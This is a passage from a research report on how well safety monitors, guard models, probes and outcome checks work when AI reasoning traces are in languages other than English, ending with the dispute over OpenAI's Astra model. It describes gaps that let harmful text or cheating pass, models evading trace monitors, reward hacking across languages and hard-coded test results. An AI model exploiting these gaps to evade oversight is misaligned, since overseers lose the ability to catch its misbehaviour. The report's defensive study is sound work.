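Costs rise further in languages that need more tokens for the same text. Bansal and Mishra dropped examples longer than 512 tokens and lost more of them in languages that XLM-R breaks into many small pieces. Suppose a trace takes 10,000 tokens in English and 30,000 in another language. Reading it directly costs three times as much as reading the English trace. Translating it first costs nine times as much, because the system must read the 30,000 original tokens, write 10,000 English tokens at five times the reading cost per token, and then read those 10,000 tokens to check them, which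 together cost as much as reading 90,000 tokens.

Longer traces can also raise more false alarms. HaloGuard's developers suggest reading long text in overlapping windows, for example 4,096 tokens at a time in steps of 2,048, and flagging the whole text if any window looks unsafe. The English trace needs four windows and the other needs 14. If every window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would flag about 4% of harmless traces in English and 13% in the other language, even if it read both equally well. Setting a separate threshold for each language, based on whole traces, would correct this.

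### Translating only when needed

*Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that selectively translates questions for a reasoning model. A monitor that selectively translates reasoning traces would also have to decide when translation is worthwhile.

The model, Qwen3-4B, first reasons about the question in its original language. At the end of the trace, a probe predicts whether the model misunderstood the question. If so, GPT-4.1 translates the question into English, and Qwen starts again with the translation at the top of its reasoning. On school maths problems, the results were:

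| Language | Questions translated | Accuracy, none translated | Accuracy, selective | Accuracy, all translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.6% | 96.5 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Korean | 5.9% | 90.7 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| Japanese | 13.1% | 85.3 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| Bengali | 26.1% | 83.2 | 86.7 | 90.4 |
| Telugu | 37.9% | 69.9 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Swahili | 86.4% | 29.3 | 81.3 | 85.3 |
| Average of all ten | 19.3% | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.4 |

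Translating about a fifth of the questions gave 83% of the benefit of translating them all. Translating a similar share of science and engineering questions gave only 42%, so how much translation can be skipped depends on how well the probe finds the misunderstandings.

If a monitor needed translation at these rates, with r = 5 and k = 1, checking would cost 1.1 times as much as direct reading for English, 2.2 times as much on average and 6.2 times as much for Swahili. The average weights every language equally, so a service with mostly English traffic would pay much less overall, but the cost per Swahili trace would stay the same.

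Developers also need a way to detect when a monitor has misread something, and asking another model is unreliable. When GPT-4.1-mini read Qwen's traces to judge whether Qwen had understood each question, it averaged 71.7% accuracy across the understood and misunderstood questions, compared with 85.5% for the probe. The probe needs access to the monitor's activations, so a developer can use it on its own monitor but not on one it rents.

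Selective translation raised the average time per question from 2.45 to 3.30 seconds in maths and from 9.27 to 13.1 seconds in science. Most of the extra time went on reasoning again from the start. Such delays matter little for a monitor that reviews traces overnight, but a monitor that has to approve each action before the model takes it will slow the model down, especially in the languages that need translating most often.

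Selective translation is hardest to apply to mixed text. As described earlier, a common language detector labelled 44% of texts with Hindi surrounded by English as English. A monitor that relied on it would leave those texts untranslated. Checking each sentence separately is safer and can be cheap. In a 1,000-word trace with one 15-word Chinese sentence, translating only that sentence adds about 9% to the cost of reading the trace. If the translator also reads the whole trace for context, the total cost roughly doubles.

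Text that mixes languages word by word, or is written in another language's script, remains a problem. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) points out that two leading multilingual guard projects don't directly study mixed Bengali and English. HaloGuard's translators were instructed never to write Hindi in Latin letters, though many people write it that way online, and its developers say it only partly covers mixed-language attacks.

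CREST does better on a set of harmful prompts that mix languages. Its F1 score of 92.5 implies that it caught 86% of them, compared with 36% for DuoGuard, another small multilingual guard. But the set contains no harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged all mixed-language text would also score well.

### Test data that native speakers have checked

Most of these figures come from machine-translated tests, and a bad translation can make a guard look better or worse than it is. Human translation reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a statistical model to find prompts in the human-translated MultiJail set that were unexpectedly hard or easy for chatbots to refuse in one language. Native speakers confirmed that some of these were severe mistranslations. Translation quality explained only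 about 1% of the unexpected differences overall, so such errors matter more for individual prompts than for averages.

Using a model to check the translations may not help in the languages that need it most. In a trial on Amharic, HaloGuard's automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts that manual review found accurate. Relying on it would have meant discarding nearly all the harmful Amharic examples, and the developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

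Translated tests also miss local harms, such as the toxic products in the Hausa example. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of harmful questions about local customs and sensitivities, the larger CREST scored 56.8, which implies that it caught only about 40% of them. Native speakers therefore need to write some of the test and label some of the results, as well as correct the translations. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) used the human verdict wherever it differed from a judge model's, and concluded that human oversight remains necessary, especially for subtle harms.

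### Grading an answer and its translation

Graders can use translation as a second opinion. The judge scores the original answer, a translator puts the answer into English, and the judge scores the translation. The reward then falls as the two scores move apart:

reward = average of the two scores − λ × difference between them

If a bad Hindi answer scores 0.9 in Hindi and 0.3 in English, the average is 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the reward is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. At this setting, the formula always gives the lower of the two scores. One reward model scored the response mentioned earlier at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. The formula would give it −4.51, so the model being trained would gain nothing from writing it in Ukrainian.

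A larger λ would itself affect which language the model uses. Suppose a good answer scores 0.8 in Hindi and 0.7 in English. With λ = 0.5 it earns 0.7, the same as if the model had written it in English. With λ = 1 it earns 0.65, so training would favour English, where there is no translation whose score could differ. Translation errors would have a similar effect, since they lower the reward for good answers and are most common in small languages.

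The penalty also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes in both languages. If the judge reads English much better than the original language, as Llama 3.1 did with toxic comments in most lower-resource languages, the English score alone may be more accurate than any combination of scores. But using only the English score wouldn't work for tasks where the wording matters, such as writing a poem in Hindi.

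No one appears to have tested the penalty in training. To test it, researchers would train copies of one model with the ordinary judge, the lower of the two scores, or the English score alone. Bilingual people would then grade the outputs without knowing which copy wrote them.

Cost may be the main obstacle. With r = 5 and k = 1, grading an answer both ways costs eight times as much as grading it once, and GRPO may need 16 graded answers per question. Grading a random tenth of the answers both ways would cost 1.7 times as much on average. That would cover too few answers to remove the incentive, but it would show which languages the judge favours before the model has learned to exploit them.

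## Checks that do not depend on the language of the text

A third remedy is to check something other than the text. Restricting a model to one language and building a multilingual monitor both still rely on reading it. A probe can measure the model's internal activations, which may be similar for the same request in English and Swahili. An outcome check tests what the output does, such as whether a program works.

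### Training a probe in English and testing it in Swahili

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training sets the weights so that, for example, harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. If the model represents harm in much the same way in English and Swahili, weights learned from English examples should also work on Swahili text, even though the sentences share no words.

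To test this, researchers train the probe on English prompts, freeze its weights and use it to score labelled Swahili prompts. They can use AUC, as in the study of toxic comments, to measure how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. They also have to check whether the English threshold still works, because a probe can rank Swahili prompts well while scoring nearly all of them below it.

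Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found some evidence of shared representations across languages. They gave models the same maths problems in 11 languages and used a logit lens to track how highly each layer ranked the correct answer. The ranking changed across layers in much the same way in every language. However, the answers are numbers, so the logit lens tracked the same token each time, and the results provide little evidence about how the model represents the rest of the problem.

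The direct comparison of activations is more informative. Activations in high-resource languages, including Chinese and Russian, were the most similar to those in English, while Japanese and Telugu were less similar. In German, the similarity was nearly as high on problems the model got wrong, so it doesn't come only from reaching the same right answer. A probe trained on English should therefore have a good chance of working on Chinese, and a worse chance in languages with little data. Chinese is the language that developers worry about most when a model mixes languages in its reasoning.

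### Harmful requests that models separate but don't refuse

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tested this kind of transfer on users' requests. A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to represent the request as harmful, or may have represented the harm but not refused. The replies look the same in both cases, so the researchers examined the activations.

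The study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, six of them low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. GPT-4o-mini labelled the replies. Its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 600, though it tended to count too many refusals.

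To build a probe, the researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and a prompt's score is how far its activations lie along it:

score = activations · (average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts), with the difference scaled to length 1

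The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including some where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though it had to be added more strongly than in English.

Harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. Language B of the made-up monitor had the same problem, which a new threshold solved. The lower scores also help reconcile the study with the weak refusal signal found in four African languages, because a much weaker signal can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

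The study's title overstates its evidence. An AUC well above 0.5 shows that the scores contain some information about harm, but it may be too little for a monitor. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.85, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts catches only about 19% of harmful ones. Even at an AUC of 0.95, it would catch only half.

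### What the intervention achieved

The researchers then used the activations to correct the model as it ran. A small classifier, which they call a gate, reads ten directions learned from the high-resource languages. If it labels a prompt harmful, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the activations, and otherwise it removes that direction. The researchers calibrated the gate with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. Averaging their results over the six languages gives:

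| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource languages | Harmful refused, low-resource, before | Harmful refused, low-resource, after | Harmless refused, low-resource, before | Harmless refused, low-resource, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

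After the intervention, Gemma nearly matched its performance in high-resource languages, with few extra refusals of harmless prompts. Qwen and Llama improved but remained far below their own high-resource performance. Some individual results were worse than the averages. In Yoruba, for example, Qwen refused 40% of harmless prompts before the intervention and 49% after it.

The researchers measure selectivity by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones. Average selectivity across the models rose from 34 to 54.5 points. The better of two earlier steering methods, adapted to the same data, reached 33.6, no improvement over the unmodified models.

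Without examples in the target language, the gate still helped Qwen and Gemma, but it lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0. A probe that carries over to a new language in one model may therefore not do so in another.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. For Gemma, the gate had labelled 94% of the unrefused harmful prompts harmless. For Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of them harmful, but adding the direction didn't make the model refuse. These correctly labelled prompts were about a quarter of all the harmful low-resource prompts given to Qwen, and the share for Llama was similar. A developer who used the gate to block requests, instead of trying to make the model refuse them, would have stopped these too.

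The probes also had some success on tests they weren't trained for. The best Gemma classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) of 93.3% on MultiJail and 90.2% on a set of Indonesian safety prompts. Llama's reached only 76.5% and 71.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests used only user prompts, so they don't show whether a probe trained on English traces of cheating would recognise cheating in a Chinese trace.

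### Hidden reasoning is uneven across languages

A probe might also help where the trace leaves something out. Liu and colleagues measured how often models had an answer before writing it. They cut off a trace partway through, made the model answer immediately and checked whether the right answer already appeared in the visible text. They did this at many cut-off points and averaged the results:

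hidden reasoning score = average over cut-offs of [accuracy × (1 − share of right answers already visible)]

If a model gets 60% of problems right after reading a third of its trace, and a quarter of those answers already appear in the text, that cut-off contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The table shows the scores of two R1-Qwen models on school maths and, in the last column, on competition problems.

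| Language | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters | 32 billion, competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Telugu | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning is strong in high-resource languages and weak in low-resource ones. But their hidden-reasoning score includes accuracy, and the models get fewer Swahili problems right at every cut-off. Dividing the score by average accuracy corrects for this. For the largest model, about 71% of early right answers in English came before the answer appeared in the text, compared with 79% in Swahili. The model does less hidden reasoning in Swahili mainly because it solves fewer problems. When it does reach a right answer early, that answer is no more likely than in English to be in the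 text already.

Some of the early answers also come from memory. The researchers changed a number in problems that the largest model had solved without a reasoning trace. The model still gave the old answer at least once in ten tries for 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones. These figures are upper limits on memorization, because the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the edited problems.

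The near-zero scores on competition maths suggest that these models had to write out hard reasoning in every language, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on monitoring traces. But the models are small by current standards. Hidden reasoning increased with model size on the easy problems, and the competition problems may be easy for a larger model.

The activations can contain information that the text lacks. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model multiple-choice questions with a hint and had it answer without writing any reasoning. Some hints pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway, and others pointed to a different one. A probe on the activations separated the two cases with an AUC of about 0.73. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, it would catch only 7% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. The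 probe is useful for studying how hints influence answers, but it is much too weak to use as an alarm.

### What probes cost

Running a probe takes little time. The June study's gate, including the change to the activations, added between 0.7% and 2.2% to the models' response time.

Access is a bigger problem. A probe needs the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through an API can't run one unless the provider offers it. Each model also has its own internal coordinates, so a direction found in Qwen can't be reused in Gemma. Developers have to retrain their probes for a new model, and should at least retest them after training an old one further.

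Collecting enough labelled data takes more work than the June study might suggest. The study used 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each of ten languages, or 4,000 in all, plus 64 in each target language, of which 32 were harmless. With 32 harmless prompts, one false alarm is a rate of about 3%, so a developer who wants a 1% rate in Swahili would need many more harmless prompts in that language.

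If a developer rewards a model for a low probe score, training can favour activations that the probe misses, just as it can favour text that avoids a word list. It is safest to use a probe only to flag problems and to keep its score out of the reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews the text and an agent that investigates.

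### Running the output

An outcome check uses neither the trace nor the activations. If a model has hard-coded the expected test results, the finished program will give wrong answers on new inputs, whichever language the model used to plan the cheating. A script can also compare the test files before and after the model's work to detect any that the model deleted or changed.

How well this works depends on how often the fault appears. If it affects a share p of inputs, then

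chance that n random tests all miss it = (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault affecting 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of getting past 100 random tests and a 5% chance of getting past 300. A fault affecting one input in a million has a 99% chance of getting past 10,000. Outcome checks are therefore good at catching ordinary cheating but likely to miss a rare fault that a person or model has planted deliberately.

Outcome checks used as graders, as in RLVR, do not stop a model from drifting between languages. A developer who relies on these checks can tolerate the drift, but may later find the traces hard to read when investigating an incident that the tests missed.

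### What no text check can guarantee

Some researchers argue that checks on a model's words have limits that better reading can't remove. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a monitor that observes a program's actions one at a time and can stop the program before its next action. The monitor is sound if it stops every forbidden sequence of actions, permissive if it never stops a permitted one, and exact if it is both.

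The paper proves that an exact monitor exists only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some procedure always determines in finite time whether a sequence is forbidden. An exact monitor would itself be such a procedure, since one could run it on any sequence and see whether it blocks it. If the rule is undecidable, any monitor that blocks every forbidden sequence also blocks infinitely many permitted ones, and any monitor that allows every permitted sequence also allows infinitely many forbidden ones.

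A program can check the rule "Never write to this folder" by comparing each file path with the folder's name, so the rule is decidable. The rule "Never write a program that would eventually delete a user's files" is undecidable in general, even if the program's comments are translated into English, because no procedure can predict what every possible program will do.

*Conflux* (2026) makes a related argument about permissions that applies to probes as well as text monitors. Suppose a model issues a request to send a file to an outside address. One user has permission to share the file and another doesn't, but the two conversations and the model's activations are identical. A defence that relies only on the request and information from the model must treat both cases the same way, so it will either block the authorised action or allow the unauthorised one. The remedy is to check a record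 of permissions that the model can't alter.

These proofs concern guarantees, not how often a monitor is wrong in practice. A monitor that catches 95% of cheating at a 1% false-alarm rate is unsound but very useful. The proofs are a good reason to enforce decidable rules, such as file permissions, outside the model. Reading traces is still useful because many of the things developers care about have no decidable rule.

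### Tracking what an output can influence

A system can also limit harm by recording where a model's output goes. *Airlock* (2026) describes such a system for groups of AI agents, in which an alert marks a faulty output as tainted. Anything that uses the output after that point becomes tainted too. If an agent writes a bad file at 10:00, the later work of an agent that reads it at 10:05 becomes suspect, but the work of an agent that read an earlier, clean version at 9:50 does not. The system pauses the tainted agents, cuts off their access to the outside and holds back the files they produced. These steps don't require reading the file's text, although something still has to raise the first alert.

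Other designs track the influence of untrusted text before anything goes wrong. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for rented models, describes a system called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program of steps. A second model processes untrusted material, such as web pages, but can't choose which tools to use. An instruction hidden in a web page therefore can't change the steps, whether it is in English or isiZulu. The drawback is that the system can't perform a task whose steps have to depend on the untrusted material, such as "do whatever this email asks".

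Tracking influence through a language model is difficult because every word it reads can affect every word it writes. DAPLab's *Information Flow Control* (2026) notes that simple trusted/untrusted labels therefore spread much too far. If an assistant reads 20 documents and one is untrusted, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* proposes passing on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. The system becomes more usable, but this requires estimating influence, and a wrong estimate can remove a label that should have stayed.

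These designs have had mixed results. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and a permission system called Progent to a coding agent that writes free-form shell commands, and found no measurable improvement in security. Only a defence built into the model helped. The researchers limit this conclusion to their adaptations. Shell commands are hard to control because one permitted command can run a whole program, whereas the original designs control separate tools with defined inputs. Most agents may need more basic protections first. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agents with operating systems and counts 65 protections that agents lack and 26 that they have only in a weakened form.

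Even perfect control of a model's actions would not prevent some harms. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the example of a robot that obeys every limit on force and speed but carries a cup to a destination chosen by an attacker. Harm can also come from the text itself. When a model recommended toxic local products in Hausa, it used no tools and violated no permissions, and any injury would have happened where no test could observe it, so catching the reply would have required a check that could interpret Hausa.

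### The dispute over Astra

Checks that don't read traces became more important in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique made OpenAI's latest model reveal less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, runs some of a model's layers several times before it writes the next token. For example, a hypothetical 60-layer model that runs 20 of its layers four times has an effective depth of 40 + 80 = 120 layers. This weakens the argument that long reasoning has to pass through text, because the model can complete more steps before it writes anything down.

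Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and others at the company replied that they had limited the use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

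The two sides disagree more about the cause and the danger than about the trend. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade its trace monitors in adversarial tests, most of which included instructions to try. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the overview describes a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no sign of coded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and says that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

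Avoiding recurrent depth probably wouldn't stop the decline in monitorability. Pachocki and colleagues' November study found that models do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text in pretraining, and that some architecture changes add to this effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with pretraining. Every developer wants better pretraining, so this pressure on monitorability applies well beyond OpenAI.

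If Astra's successors write down less of their reasoning, language rewards, translation and multilingual monitors will have less text to use. A monitor could then perform equally well in English and Chinese only because the important step isn't written in either language. Probes could still read the model's activations, but they need labelled examples of misbehaviour, which developers now often find by reading traces. Outcome checks could supply some of those labels. For example, a coding task in which the model provably cheated gives the probe a positive example even if the model wrote nothing about its plan.
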